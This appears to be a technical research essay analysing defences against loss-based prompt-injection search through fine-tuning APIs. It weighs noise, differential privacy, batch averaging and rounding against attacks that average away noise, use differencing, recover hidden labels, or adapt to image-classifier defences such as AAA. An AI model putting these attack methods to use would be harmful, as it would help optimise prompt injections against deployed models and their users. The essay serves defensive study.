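Differential privacy suits an organisation that wants to publish statistics about other people's records for readers who don't know what the records contain. An attacker using a fine-tuning service wrote the records and wants to learn the probability the model assigns to them. Differential privacy doesn't limit what the reported losses reveal about the model, because the model is the same whichever examples the attacker submits. It limits only how well someone can tell apart two training files that differ in one example. This happens to obstruct an attacker who submits each candidate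 once, but not one who changes many examples at a time.

*Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores* (Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2021) studies a case where the secret is in the data. A server holds the correct yes-or-no labels for a test set. A contestant submits a predicted probability for each example and gets back the average cross-entropy loss. The contestant can choose the probabilities so that every possible set of labels produces a different loss.

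Their simplest method gives each example its own prime number. The contestant can convert the reported loss into the product of the primes of the "yes" examples, then factorise it. With five examples and the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11, a product of 165 is 3 × 5 × 11, so the second, third and fifth labels are "yes". On a set of 25,000 film reviews, limited numerical precision meant that one score gave only 49% of the labels correctly. With 5,000 scores, the attack recovered all of them.

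Adding noise to the loss did not stop the contestant from recovering the labels. A contestant who knows the largest possible error can choose probabilities extreme enough that any two sets of labels give losses more than twice that error apart. In simulations with errors of up to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, the contestant could recover sets of 12, 8 and 6 labels respectively from one score, and much longer sets from several scores.

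This worked because the contestant could make the differences between losses as large as necessary. Noise gives little protection when nothing limits the loss. Someone searching for a prompt injection can choose the text, but the model determines the probabilities, so they can't simply push two candidates' losses further apart.

Aggarwal and colleagues suggest flipping some of the labels at random before computing the loss, so that a contestant who recovers a label can't be sure it is the true one. This defence wouldn't be useful in fine-tuning, because the customer already knows the desired outputs, and replacing some of them at random would spoil the training data.

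### Repeated reports and privacy budgets

If the service draws new noise for every report, an attacker can average it away by submitting the same candidate repeatedly. With Laplace noise, taking the median requires only about half as many reports as taking the mean. If the noise has a scale of 10, reducing the error to 0.1 takes about 20,000 reports with the mean or 10,000 with the median.

Differential privacy accounts for repeated releases through composition, which adds up their guarantees. In the basic version, k releases at level ε together satisfy level kε. To keep the total at ε, a vendor would have to make the Laplace scale k times larger for each release.

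Steinke proves that no better general rule is possible if the guarantee allows no exceptions. But in the example used for the proof, the worst result occurs only when all k errors fall on the same side of zero, which has a probability of 2^(−k). Allowing a small failure probability therefore gives a much better total when ε is small. The usual formula, called advanced composition, appears in *On Differentially Private Sampling from Gaussian and Product Distributions* (2023):

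total ε = (√(2k × ln(1/δ)) + k × (e^ε − 1)) × ε

When ε is small enough, the first term dominates and the total grows with √k instead of k.

For each task, the search by Labunets and colleagues used 90 jobs of 1,000 examples, which produced 90,000 reported losses. Counting these losses record by record would make the search look harmless, because nearly every candidate was a new record that the service scored once. The service rescored only the current prompt from round to round, to compare it with its replacements. Each of the other records would have kept its full guarantee of ε = 1 while the attacker collected 90,000 scores from the same model.

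A meaningful privacy budget must cover everything one account receives. The table therefore treats all 90,000 losses as releases about a single secret, with C = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁶.

| ε for each loss | Laplace scale | Total ε, basic | Total ε, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 90,000 | 156,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000 | 900 | 25 |
| 0.00061 | 16,000 | 55 | 1 |

Both totals are upper limits, so the lower one applies. Keeping the total at 1 requires Laplace noise with a scale of about 16,000, but the losses can only range from 0 to 10, so the reported values would be practically useless.

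In practice, an account budget would cap the number of losses a customer could read. If the vendor set a total of 10 for each account and deducted 1 for every average it reported, the account would get ten averages. A developer who looked only at the average for each epoch could run three jobs of three epochs. The OpenAI customer whose largest job produced a file of 1,500 lines would use up the budget before that job was 1% complete.

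An attacker could still fill each job with copies of one candidate and get ten accurate scores. But ten scores are enough for only one small step of a greedy search, and scoring 90,000 candidates this way would take 9,000 accounts. Most of this protection comes from the cap, since the attacker would be hardly better off if the vendor reported the same ten averages without noise.

A strict cap is hard to maintain because a vendor would probably have to renew the budget every month or so, and each renewal would weaken the guarantee. Francis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the only two working deployments of differential privacy they knew of, at Google and Apple, effectively allowed unlimited privacy loss. They were promoting a rival approach, but fine-tuning vendors would also face the pressure they describe, because developers often run many jobs before they are satisfied.

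Labunets and colleagues point out that an attacker could also spread the search over several Google accounts with free trial credits. Carlini and colleagues considered a similar limit on how often customers could query the same prompt, as a defence against model theft. To enforce it against people with several accounts, the vendor would have to pool every customer's queries, which creates a privacy risk.

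### Noise fixed by the input

A vendor can prevent simple averaging by giving the same example the same error every time. The service would combine the example's text with a secret key and use the result to seed its random number generator. MemGuard, the defence against membership inference, fixed its random choices in a similar way.

Francis and colleagues describe how Denning and colleagues, working on databases decades ago, proposed generating the noise from the query itself and immediately recognised its weakness. An analyst can add a condition that excludes no one, such as "age under 1,000", and get the same true answer with different noise.

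Diffix tries to stop analysts from averaging out its noise by using what its designers call sticky layered noise. It adds a separate error for each condition in a query, rather than one for the whole query. Suppose an analyst wants the exact number of people in the computer science department. They could ask for the number aged 20 and the number not aged 20, add the two, repeat this for 21, 22 and so on, and average the totals. Every pair has the same true total, so with one error per query, the errors would average out. Diffix instead attaches the same error to "department = computer science" in every query, so that error stays in the average.

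Each condition also gets a second error, which depends on exactly which people match the query. Without it, an analyst could compare two queries whose matches differ by one person and see that person's effect, since the fixed errors would cancel.

Gadotti, Houssiau and colleagues (2018), in *When the Signal is in the Noise*, used this second layer to attack the system. Suppose an attacker knows that Bob is the only person of his age in his postcode, and wants to find out whether he has a certain disease. The attacker asks how many people in the postcode don't have the disease, then asks again, excluding people of Bob's age. If Bob has the disease, he is in neither group, so both queries match the same people and most of the noise cancels when the attacker subtracts one answer from the other. If he doesn't have it, the groups differ by one person and the noise doesn't cancel.

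The attacker then repeats the pair of queries with extra conditions that exclude nobody. Bob has the disease if the difference between the two answers is the same every time, and doesn't if it varies.

On four real datasets, this attack worked on at least 93% of users and was right 93.3% to 97.1% of the time, with a median of 304 queries per user. Another version used at most 32 queries and was right 91.7% of the time, but it worked on only 55.4% of users. Gadotti and colleagues conclude that limiting the number of queries would not have protected Diffix.

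Only part of this attack would work against fine-tuning loss. Diffix leaked information because its noise depended on hidden data. If a fine-tuning service computed its noise only from a secret key and the text the customer submitted, a change in the noise would reveal nothing about the model. The other weakness would remain, because an attacker could submit small variations of a candidate and get new noise for each one.

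Averaging over variations is less precise than averaging over exact repeats, since the variations have slightly different true losses. If those losses have a standard deviation of v, the average of r variations has an error of

√((σ² + v²) / r)

When the noise is much larger than v, this is almost as good as repeating the same candidate. When v is as large as the spread between candidates, the attacker is measuring a family of similar prompts, which may still show which family to explore. The search on Gemini already did something similar when it averaged the losses of several candidates at each position to decide which token to change, before testing replacements for it.

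Giving similar examples the same error would leave the order of candidates in a greedy search unchanged, because the candidates are themselves similar, often differing by one token. A vendor would need errors that differ between competing candidates but stay the same across variations of one candidate. The service can't easily distinguish a competing candidate from a variation, because both are small edits to the same text.

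Layered noise might work better. If the service tied one error to each token, the error for the token under test would remain when the attacker varied the rest of the prompt. But the attacker could test that token in many other prompts, estimate its error and subtract it. Making the error also depend on the surrounding text would prevent this, but changing that text would then produce fresh errors again. Diffix was designed around a simple query language in which it is clear where one condition ends and the next begins, and ordinary text has no such structure.

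Fixed noise still has some value because it forces an attacker to find variations that leave the loss nearly unchanged, and to use extra examples on them. It would also defeat an attacker who relied only on exact repeats.

### Noise on a language model's scores

Carlini and colleagues tested noise as a defence against their own attack, which recovers a model's final layer. They simulated a service that adds normally distributed noise to the logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, and reuses that noise whenever a customer repeats a prompt. They added the noise to logits they had already recovered from GPT-2 and from OpenAI's ada and babbage models, then ran the attack again.

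They measured the error in the recovered layer at different noise levels, but not how much worse the model's answers became, so the experiment covers only the security side of the trade-off.

A related test suggests that noise small enough to preserve a model's performance may also be too small to stop an attack. Companies often store a model's weights with fewer digits to save memory, which slightly changes its outputs. Earlier work had found that this usually has little effect on performance. Carlini and colleagues tried their attack on Llama-7B, an open model, with 16, 8 and 4 bits per weight, and it recovered the same layer width with the same number of queries each time.

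Adding noise to a reported fine-tuning loss should disrupt users less than adding noise to logits. If a service adds noise to the logits before choosing the next token, the model's answers can change for every customer. Noise on the reported loss does not change the model or its answers, so it affects only developers who use the loss to make decisions. The same relative amount of noise might also hinder a prompt search more than it hinders extracting a layer or recovering text from gradients, because those attacks combine many numbers, which averages out much of the error.

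Carlini and colleagues also used noise as a decoy. They added dimensions filled with random values to GPT-2's final layer, which made the model appear to be 1,024 units wide instead of 768. A decoy works less well against a prompt search because the attacker can test promising prompts directly.

Withholding log probabilities had a more measurable effect, though it did not stop the attack. The paper's most precise attack with log probabilities needed a quarter of a query per logit and recovered each logit to 23 bits. The best attack without them needed 3.7 queries per logit, about 15 times as many, and reached 18 bits.

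## Returning only batch averages

Averaging seems to be the only one of the three defences that a vendor has used against this attack. In April 2025, Google raised the minimum learning rate on the Gemini API and set the minimum batch size to four. Google told Labunets and colleagues that attackers could "no longer correlate the reported loss values to the individual inputs". That claim depends on both minimums.

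### What each limit does

The limit on the learning rate affects whether the service scores every candidate on the same weights. At a rate close to zero, the weights hardly change during a job, so the losses all describe nearly the same model. At a normal rate, each step changes the weights. The candidates in a prompt search share a desired output, and each step makes that output more probable, so later candidates get lower losses just because they come later. If the candidates' losses have a spread of 0.1 and each step lowers all of them by 0.01, this drift is as large as the spread after ten steps. An attacker who knew the order of the candidates could subtract a smooth trend, but real training is less regular.

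The first loss reported in each job still describes the original model, because training normally computes a batch's loss before using it to update the weights. A search using only these first losses would need a new job for each one, making it much slower but no less accurate. A vendor could partly prevent this by leaving the first few losses out of the report.

Labunets and colleagues argued that restricting such settings was unlikely to work as a general defence, because ordinary developers need them too. Datasets of different sizes call for different learning rates, and a low rate often makes training more stable. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* and OpenAI both suggest a lower rate to avoid overfitting. But the attack used rates far too low to train anything, so a vendor could exclude those and still leave developers a useful range. How much this would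 restrict developers depends on where the vendor sets the minimum.

A minimum batch size also restricts training. With batches of four, a developer with 50 examples gets 12 or 13 updates per epoch instead of 50. A vendor could avoid this by letting customers train on one example at a time and reporting the mean loss of every four steps.

### Vendors' limits since then

Nobody seems to have published a test of the attack against the restricted service, which lasted less than two months. Google's *Fine-tuning with the Gemini API*, last updated in November 2025, says the company plans to bring tuning back. Google still offers tuning on its enterprise platform, where customers can set the number of epochs, the adapter size and a learning-rate multiplier, but Google Cloud lists no setting for batch size.

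OpenAI began enforcing a minimum learning rate around January 2025, before Labunets and colleagues reported anything to the company. Its documentation still lists a wide choice of batch sizes, but OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs in January 2027.

Amazon's limits depend on the model. For Anthropic's Claude 3 models, AWS's *Custom model hyperparameters* gives a minimum batch size of four, a default of 32, and a minimum learning rate of a tenth of the standard one. Other models have higher or lower minimums, and some have no batch setting. The limits may exist for efficiency rather than security, since larger batches make better use of hardware. According to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · Advanced Generative AI Developer*, Amazon's reference still covers models that customers can no longer tune, and Claude 3 Haiku, the last Claude 3 model on the tuning list, reaches end of life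 on September 10, 2026.

### The arithmetic of a mean

If the loss of one example in a batch of B changes by d and the other losses stay the same, the mean changes by d/B. Averaging therefore shrinks the differences between candidates but keeps their order. An attacker who tests each candidate in a batch with the same other examples can still find the best one, as long as the service reports the mean precisely.

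If every example in the batch is a different candidate, the other B − 1 losses act as noise added to each candidate's own loss. When the losses are independent and have a spread of s, this noise has a scale of s√(B − 1), or about 1.7s for a batch of four and 5.6s for a batch of 32.

The next table uses the same model as before, with normally distributed losses, and gives the attacker 1,000 examples per step. In the third column, each batch contains one candidate, and the other examples stay fixed. In the last column, every example is a candidate, and the search picks a random candidate from the batch with the lowest mean loss.

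| Batch size | Number of batches | Gain with one candidate per batch | Gain when every example is a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3.24s | 3.24s |
| 4 | 250 | 2.82s | 1.41s |
| 10 | 100 | 2.51s | 0.79s |
| 40 | 25 | 1.97s | 0.31s |
| 250 | 4 | 1.03s | 0.07s |

If an attacker controls the batches, a minimum batch size of four would reduce their gain from each step by only about 13%. Even batches of 250 would leave them nearly a third of the original gain.

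The last column also overstates the protection from averaging. After finding the best batch of four, an attacker could score its members separately, which would raise the average gain from 1.41s to 2.44s using only 16 more examples.

The search on Gemini chose which position in the prompt to change by comparing 40 mean losses, each taken over 25 candidates. It used half of the 90 jobs per task for this. Those jobs would have been just as useful if the service had returned only these means, otherwise unaltered.

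### Random batches

An attacker can keep the other examples in a batch the same only by controlling which examples are batched together. A service can prevent this by drawing batches at random, but how much that helps depends on whether the attacker can find out which examples shared a batch.

Random batches offer limited protection if the attacker can find out which candidates were in each batch. The other candidates in the batch are different each time, so averaging over r appearances of a candidate reduces the noise they add to its estimated loss from s√(B − 1) to s√((B − 1)/r), where B is the batch size and s is the standard deviation of losses across candidates. With batches of four, 12 appearances reduce this noise to s/2. The attacker could do better still by treating the batch means as a set of equations and solving for the individual losses.

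If attackers can't find out which candidates are in each batch, they can't tell which ones produced a low mean. Keeping the batches secret therefore matters more than randomising them. Gemini's service shuffled the examples but didn't use a new order for each job, so researchers could match most losses to candidates.

Labunets and colleagues concluded that a fresh shuffle for every job would not prevent the attack, because an attacker could still obtain losses one at a time by putting a single candidate in each job. But testing a thousand candidates would then take a thousand jobs instead of one. A secret shuffle would make it harder for developers to repeat a training run exactly. The vendor would also have to check that none of the other figures it reports reveals which examples were in a batch.

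### Combining averages with noise or rounding

Averaging over a batch of B strengthens the other two defences. It divides each candidate's effect on the returned loss by B, so noise added to the mean is B times larger relative to that effect. Rounding the mean to a step of Δ is equivalent to rounding the candidate's own loss to a step of BΔ.

The table below shows how much of the error-free gain remains in a step with 1,000 candidates, each in its own batch with fixed companions.

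| Change to the reported mean | Batch of 1 | Batch of 4 | Batch of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Noise with a scale of s | 71% | 24% | 3% |
| Rounding with a step of 3s | 67% | 19% | 2% |

To get this benefit, the vendor has to keep the noise the same size as the batch grows, but the formula from differential privacy would shrink it, because it scales noise to C/n.

These figures also assume that the attacker can't fill a batch with copies of one candidate. With B copies, the mean changes by the full difference d, and the single report has noise σ. Averaging still offers some protection, because if the B examples were reported separately, the attacker could average the reports and reduce the noise to σ/√B. For the same number of examples, the attacker therefore faces √B times as much noise, or twice as much with batches of four.

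This smaller advantage disappears with rounding. If a batch contains only copies of one example, its mean loss rounded to a step of Δ reveals exactly as much as that example's own loss rounded to the same step. When a batch mixes a candidate with other examples, the attacker can also replace those examples to shift the rounding boundaries. This moves every candidate's mean by the same amount, as a known offset would, and can free a search that has stalled just above a boundary. Averaging therefore seems to combine better with noise than with rounding.

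A vendor also has to alter every other figure from which the loss can be calculated. AWS reports both the loss and the perplexity for each training step. Perplexity is normally e raised to the power of the mean loss per token, so anyone with a precise perplexity value can calculate the loss. The vendor should alter the loss first and then calculate the perplexity from the altered value.

### When the attacker chooses what to average

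Averages can reveal individual values when the person asking chooses which records go into them. Suppose ten employees earn £50,000 on average, and the average rises to £52,000 when an eleventh joins. The new employee's salary must be 11 × 52,000 − 10 × 50,000, or £72,000. Statisticians call this differencing. Refusing to report averages for small groups doesn't prevent it, because both groups can be large.

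A minimum batch size is the same kind of rule and has the same weakness. If two batches of four each contain one candidate and the same three other examples, and their mean losses are 1.60 and 1.55, the two candidates' losses differ by 0.20.

*Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows that small errors don't solve the problem either. In its model, a database holds one secret bit, 0 or 1, for each of n people. An analyst can ask how many members of any group have a 1, and the database adds some error to each answer. If the errors are all much smaller than √n, the analyst can reconstruct nearly the whole database by asking about random groups, without needing many more groups than there are people.

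A reconstruction with many wrong bits would usually give a count for a random group that differs from the true count by an amount on the order of √n. If the errors in the answers are smaller than that, an attacker can rule the reconstruction out. For a database of 10,000 people, √n is 100, and a random group has about 5,000 members, so the errors have to be around 2% of the group's size before they offer much protection. This result helped to motivate differential privacy.

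In a prompt search, the candidates' losses correspond to the secret bits and the batches to the groups. Hiding losses in averages would therefore fail against an attacker who knows what is in each batch and faces little noise. The attacker would still need more examples, since working out 1,000 unrelated losses takes about 1,000 averages and each average uses B examples. A greedy search can use fewer averages because it needs to find only one good candidate.

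### Recovering hidden labels from one average

A single average can sometimes reveal every individual value, as in the prime-number attack by Aggarwal and colleagues on hidden yes-or-no labels. In their five-label example, the attacker assigns each label a prime p and predicts "yes" with probability p/(1 + p), so the primes 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 give predictions of 2/3, 3/4, 5/6, 7/8 and 11/12.

Suppose the true labels are no, yes, yes, no, yes. The loss depends on the probability that the contestant gave to each true label:

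loss = −(1/5) × ln(1/3 × 3/4 × 5/6 × 1/8 × 11/12) = −(1/5) × ln(55/2304) ≈ 0.7470

The contestant multiplies the loss by −5 and takes the exponential, which gives 55/2304. Multiplying this by 3 × 4 × 6 × 8 × 12, or 6,912, gives 165, whose prime factors identify the three "yes" labels.

Rounding can defeat this version of the attack. Five labels have 32 possible combinations, whose losses differ from one another by at least 0.009, so three decimal places are enough to tell them apart. With one decimal place, the reported loss would be 0.7, and the closest match would be 210 (2 × 3 × 5 × 7), which gives three wrong labels out of five.

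Each extra label doubles the number of combinations, so a longer list needs a more precise score. An earlier paper, *On Primes, Log-Loss Scores and (No) Privacy* (Aggarwal, Xu and colleagues, 2020), shows the limit with a counting argument. A score with φ digits can take about 10^φ different values, while n labels have 2^n combinations, so a 15-digit score can distinguish all the combinations of at most 49 labels. If the server also reports a second measure of accuracy, the contestant may need only about half as many digits in each. Fine-tuning services often report the share of tokens the model predicted correctly as well as the loss, so a vendor that rounds the loss should also consider how much an attacker could learn from that share.

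The 2021 paper gives the number of scores a contestant needs to recover N labels. This number depends on φ, the number of bits the computer uses for each number, and τ, the largest possible error in a score.

| Score | Precision | Scores needed, ignoring constant factors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Unlimited | 1 |
| Exact | φ bits | 1 + Nφ × 2^(−φ/4) |
| Error of up to τ | Unlimited | 1, but about 2^N calculations |
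| Error of up to τ | φ bits | N/log N + N/log(φ/(Nτ)) |

The bound for exact scores with φ bits seems too optimistic. With 64 bits, it implies that each score could reveal about a thousand labels, but a 64-bit score has at most 2^64 possible values, so it can't reveal more than 64. The proof covers whether the computer can represent the contestant's predictions, but not the precision of the score. The experiments are consistent with the lower limit. With ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, one score always gave the correct labels for up to 10 examples and never did for more than 47. On larger datasets, Aggarwal and colleagues used one score for every five labels, but didn't look for the fewest scores that would work.

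For scores with errors, they also describe a simpler method that recovers one label at a time. The contestant predicts 0.5 for every example except one. A prediction of 0.5 has a loss of ln 2 whether the label is "yes" or "no", so those examples add a constant to the total, as the unchanged examples in a batch do. The contestant then makes the remaining prediction extreme enough that its two possible losses differ by more than 2Nτ. After the server divides by N, the two possible scores still differ by more than 2τ, so errors of up to τ can't obscure the label.

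Someone searching for a prompt injection through a fine-tuning service can't control the losses in this way and also has a different aim. The contestant wants to recover hidden labels, and each label allows only two possible losses, both of which the contestant knows in advance. The attacker already knows the desired outputs and wants to learn the loss itself, which could be any positive number. An average of four unknown losses gives one equation with four unknowns, and extra decimal places don't solve it. So averaging hides individual losses better than it hides labels, at least when the attacker doesn't know any of the losses in the batch.

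Aggarwal and colleagues suggest that a server could protect its labels by scoring only a random subset of the examples and keeping the subset's size secret. A fine-tuning service could similarly leave some examples out of each reported mean. A candidate would then affect only some of the reports, so an attacker would need more reports, but copies of the candidate would again get around this.

### Batches, epochs and whole jobs

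A vendor could also average over an epoch or a whole job. The OpenAI customer whose largest job had 4,000 examples and three epochs probably used batches of eight. For a job of that size, the next table shows how the averages change if one example's loss is 0.18 lower throughout, ignoring any changes to the weights.

| Average over | Values reported | Change in the reported value |
|---|---|---|
| Each batch | 1,500 | 0.0225 |
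| Each epoch | 3 | 0.000045 |
| Whole job | 1 | 0.000045 |

Averaging over an epoch makes light rounding much more effective. If an epoch has 1,000 examples, rounding its average loss to three decimal places has the same effect as rounding a single candidate's loss to a whole number, yet a developer could still read an average of 0.134 exactly. But the customer decides how many examples to submit, and in a job with 10 examples, the same rounding would be equivalent to rounding a candidate's loss only to the nearest 0.01. A vendor could compensate by rounding more coarsely for smaller jobs. The same rules would have to cover the validation loss, because averaging does nothing if the validation set contains a single example.

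An attacker could still fill a whole job with copies of one candidate, so longer averages help mainly because each job returns very few useful numbers. If each job had returned one average, the search on Gemini would have needed 90,000 jobs per task instead of 90 to collect as many losses. At ten minutes per job, running them one after another would take about 21 months instead of 15 hours. Small jobs might finish sooner, since Labunets and colleagues report start-up delays of a few seconds to several minutes. An attacker could also run many jobs at once.

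An attacker with 90 averages could score fewer candidates per step. Under the normal model, comparing two or three per step works best, for a total gain of about 25s. The original search, with 45 steps of 1,000 candidates each, would gain about 146s. Even 25s is probably far too high, because the best of three random changes will often be worse than the current prompt.

Averaging over a whole job would make the loss almost useless to developers. A job in which the loss falls steadily from 2.0 to 0.2 would have the same average as one in which it stays at 1.1. Epoch averages would show the difference, and they give an attacker little more than a job average does. If the vendor also enforces a minimum learning rate, training on the attacker's examples in the first epoch changes the model, so later averages no longer describe the original model.

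## Altered scores tested against query attacks on image classifiers

The estimates so far rest on a simple model of a search, but researchers have run real tests on a similar search, the query attack on image classifiers. The attacker makes small changes to a picture until the classifier mislabels it, using the scores the service returns to decide which changes to keep. Researchers have altered those scores in several ways and measured how often the attacks still succeed.

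Suppose a classifier gives a photo a probability of 0.90 for "cat" and 0.06 for "dog". The attacker wants to shrink the gap between the top two scores, called the margin. They change the picture slightly, submit it, and keep the change if the margin falls. The attack succeeds once "dog" overtakes "cat". This is a greedy search that tests one candidate at a time. A limit on the total change keeps the picture looking almost the same to a person.

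Square, one of the strongest of these attacks, changes random square patches of the picture. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) ran it against five defences, including their own. They used 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard test set with ten classes, and allowed 1,000 queries per photograph. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 5% of its range.

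| Defence | Attack success rate | Average queries in a successful attack | Loss of accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 112 | – |
| Noise added to the image | 80.5% | 179 | 1% |
| Noise added to the raw scores | 64.1% | 114 | 0.6% |
| Raw scores multiplied by a random number | 47.3% | 91 | 0% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 82 | 0.1% |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 11 | 0% |

Every defence lowered the attack's success rate, but even against the best one the attack still worked on nearly a third of the images. The attacks that beat Gradient Confusion needed only 11 queries on average. An attacker can't learn much from 11 scores, so many of these attacks probably succeeded with little information from the scores. Repeating the attack with random numbers in place of the scores, as Labunets and colleagues did on Gemini, would show how many images it can beat without them.

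The effect also depends on the type of attack. When the service added noise to the image, the success rate of Bandit, which estimates a gradient from small differences between scores, fell from 98.0% to 41.5%. Square's fell only to 80.5%. Estimating a gradient magnifies errors because it divides a small difference in score by a small step, whereas Square only checks which of two scores is lower. A greedy prompt search is more like Square in this respect.

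### Noise on the image or on the scores

*On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) reported that adding a little noise to each submitted image neutralised most query attacks. That claim holds poorly for the Square attack (80.5% in the table).

*Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) reports that the defender's noise has to be large compared with the attacker's steps. When both were 0.01, a gradient-estimating attack called NES almost never failed. An attacker can respond to larger noise by taking larger steps, but steps that are too large make the attack fail more often. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, raising the step size from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the failure rates of NES and another attack, Bandit, from about 5% to 23% and 26% respectively.

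Qin and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the number of queries an attacker needs. When the noise is large, this limit grows roughly with the square of the noise-to-step ratio. As Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) point out in *Dashed Line Defense*, an upper limit can't establish that an attacker needs at least a certain number of queries, which is what a defender wants to know.

Noise on the scores looks like a much stronger defence in Aithal and Li's experiments. They allowed NES a million queries to make a classifier give ImageNet photographs a particular wrong label. The attack always worked without noise, but its success rate fell to 20% with a noise scale of 0.0001 and to 2% with a scale of 0.01.

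Those noise scales would be far too small for a fine-tuning loss. Aithal and Li added noise to probabilities, and the probability of a wrong label is usually tiny at the start of an attack. Noise of 0.01 on the probability would hide a rise from 0.0001 to 0.0002. The same rise lowers the loss by 0.69, so noise of 0.01 on the loss would hardly obscure it.

A vendor could instead add the noise to the probability and then take the logarithm. This would distort high losses heavily and low losses very little, which could hinder a prompt search because it usually starts with a high loss. But the same noise would also ruin the loss for an honest developer with long outputs, which have tiny probabilities even when the model predicts them well. For example, if a model gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.9, the whole output has a probability of about 0.00003.

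Aithal and Li also tested rounding. They cut the scores from 32 bits to 8, 4 and 2 bits, and neither of the two attacks they tried became less successful. One of them succeeded on 99.89% of CIFAR-10 images at every setting. This is odd, because two bits allow only four values. If those values were evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they would be 0.33 apart, while the probability of the wrong label typically changed by about 0.0002 between queries. Rounding should have hidden almost all of the changes the attack relied on. It probably preserved small probabilities in some way, for example by spacing the values unevenly, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of rounding a loss to a fixed step.

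### Multiplying the scores by a random number

Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh (2026), in *Random Logit Scaling*, propose multiplying all of a classifier's raw scores by one random number, drawn afresh for each query. In the version in the table, the number is between 0.5 and 10. Because it is positive, the classes stay in the same order and the predicted label never changes. If the number is m, the ratio between any two probabilities becomes

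new ratio = (old ratio)^m

If two classes have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, their ratio is 4. With m = 0.5, the ratio becomes 2, and the service reports 0.67 and 0.33. With m = 3, it becomes 64, and the service reports 0.985 and 0.015. The margin for the same image can therefore jump from 0.33 to 0.97 between two queries.

Dashtbani and colleagues measured how much an attacker gained by averaging repeated queries of the same image when Square could take 1,000 steps:

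| Defence | One query per step | Ten queries per step |
|---|---|---|
| Noise added to the image | 56.8% | 82.7% |
| Noise added to the raw scores | 56.5% | 69.9% |
| Random scaling | 40.5% | 55.5% |

Random scaling was the most effective defence. It also did best in a separate test with 100 queries per step, where the attack succeeded on 74% of images, compared with 84% for both kinds of noise. But attackers may have a better response to it than averaging. The random number multiplies every gap between raw scores equally, so it cancels out when an attacker divides one gap by another. Anyone who sees the probabilities of three or more classes could use that ratio as a score. This would not work against a service that returned a single loss.

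The defence also makes the classifier's confidence less reliable. Its calibration error, the typical gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 2.7% to 4.0%.

Multiplying each fine-tuning loss by its own random factor would add noise in proportion to the loss. If the factor had a standard deviation of 10%, the error would be 0.5 on a loss of 5 but only 0.013 on a loss of 0.134. A developer would get more accurate figures as training progressed, but an attacker would also get more accurate figures as the prompt improved.

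### Scores that point the wrong way

AAA, short for "adversarial attack on attackers", makes improvements look like setbacks. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, divide the range of possible margins into intervals and reverse the direction of change inside each one. They use the margin between raw scores, which can be much larger than 1, and intervals 6 wide. In the simplest version, AAA-linear, a true margin between 0 and 6 is reported as

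reported margin = 6 − true margin

If the attacker finds a change that lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the reported margin rises from 1 to 2, and the attacker discards the change. The reported margin still falls from one interval to the next, so it remains roughly right. It also stays positive, so the predicted label doesn't change. AAA also adjusts the classifier's confidence, which cut the calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.5% to 2.5%. After 2,500 queries by the Square attack, an undefended classifier labelled 0.1% of images correctly, and one with AAA-linear labelled 80.6% correctly.

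An attacker's obvious response is to keep changes that make the reported margin worse. Chen and colleagues tried this with 100 queries, and accuracy under AAA-linear fell from 81.4% to 57.3%. They therefore designed AAA-sine, in which the reported margin rises and falls in a wave. Under the same attack, its accuracy fell only from 78.3% to 76.4%. They also argued that a real attacker would not know about the defence and would have to use queries to discover it.

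Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues both found a simple way round AAA-sine. The attacker looks for lower margins until progress stops, then for higher ones until that stops, and keeps switching. This doesn't require knowing the width of the intervals or the shape of the wave. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, it raised Square's success rate against AAA-sine from 45.8% to 81.4%. Like MemGuard, AAA looked strong until researchers adapted their attacks to it.

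### The broken staircase

Fu and colleagues designed Dashed Line Defense to mislead an attacker in both directions. It also divides margins into intervals, but cuts each interval into narrow stripes that alternate between two rules. With their settings, the rules for a true margin x between 0 and 6 are:

upper branch: reported margin = 1.8 + 0.7x

lower branch: reported margin = 1.8 − 0.3x

On the upper branch a better image gets a lower reported margin, as it should, but on the lower branch it gets a higher one. Each stripe is 0.12 wide, so a small improvement often moves an image from one branch to the other. A graph of reported against true margins looks like a staircase made of broken lines.

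| True margin | Branch | Reported margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4.38 | Upper | 4.87 |
| 4.26 | Lower | 0.52 |
| 4.14 | Upper | 4.70 |
| 4.02 | Lower | 0.59 |

An attacker who starts at 4.38 and finds an image at 4.26 sees a large improvement and accepts it. After that, both better images in the table look worse, as does every other improvement within the interval. To make further progress, the attacker has to find a change large enough to leave the interval.

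Fu and colleagues tested the defence on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with several classifiers and 2,500 queries per photograph. These are the shares of images that one of them, RegNet-Y, still labelled correctly under four versions of Square:

| Attacker's rule | No defence | AAA-linear | AAA-sine | Dashed Line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 3.1% | 79.9% | 61.7% | 76.4% |
| Reverse direction when stuck | 6.9% | 17.5% | 41.5% | 77.7% |
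| Accept half of the worse images | 32.4% | 76.7% | 62.1% | 69.4% |
| Accept worse images less often over time | 61.5% | 68.5% | 62.6% | 66.3% |

Reversing direction cut AAA-linear's accuracy from 79.9% to 17.5% but had no effect on Dashed Line. Dashed Line's lowest accuracy was 66.3%, under simulated annealing, a method that often accepts worse images early on and then becomes stricter.

That figure probably overstates the defence's strength, since the test mainly shows that these particular adaptations were weak. Even without a defence, simulated annealing left 61.5% of images correctly labelled, compared with 3.1% for the standard rule. Dashed Line improved on that by less than five points.

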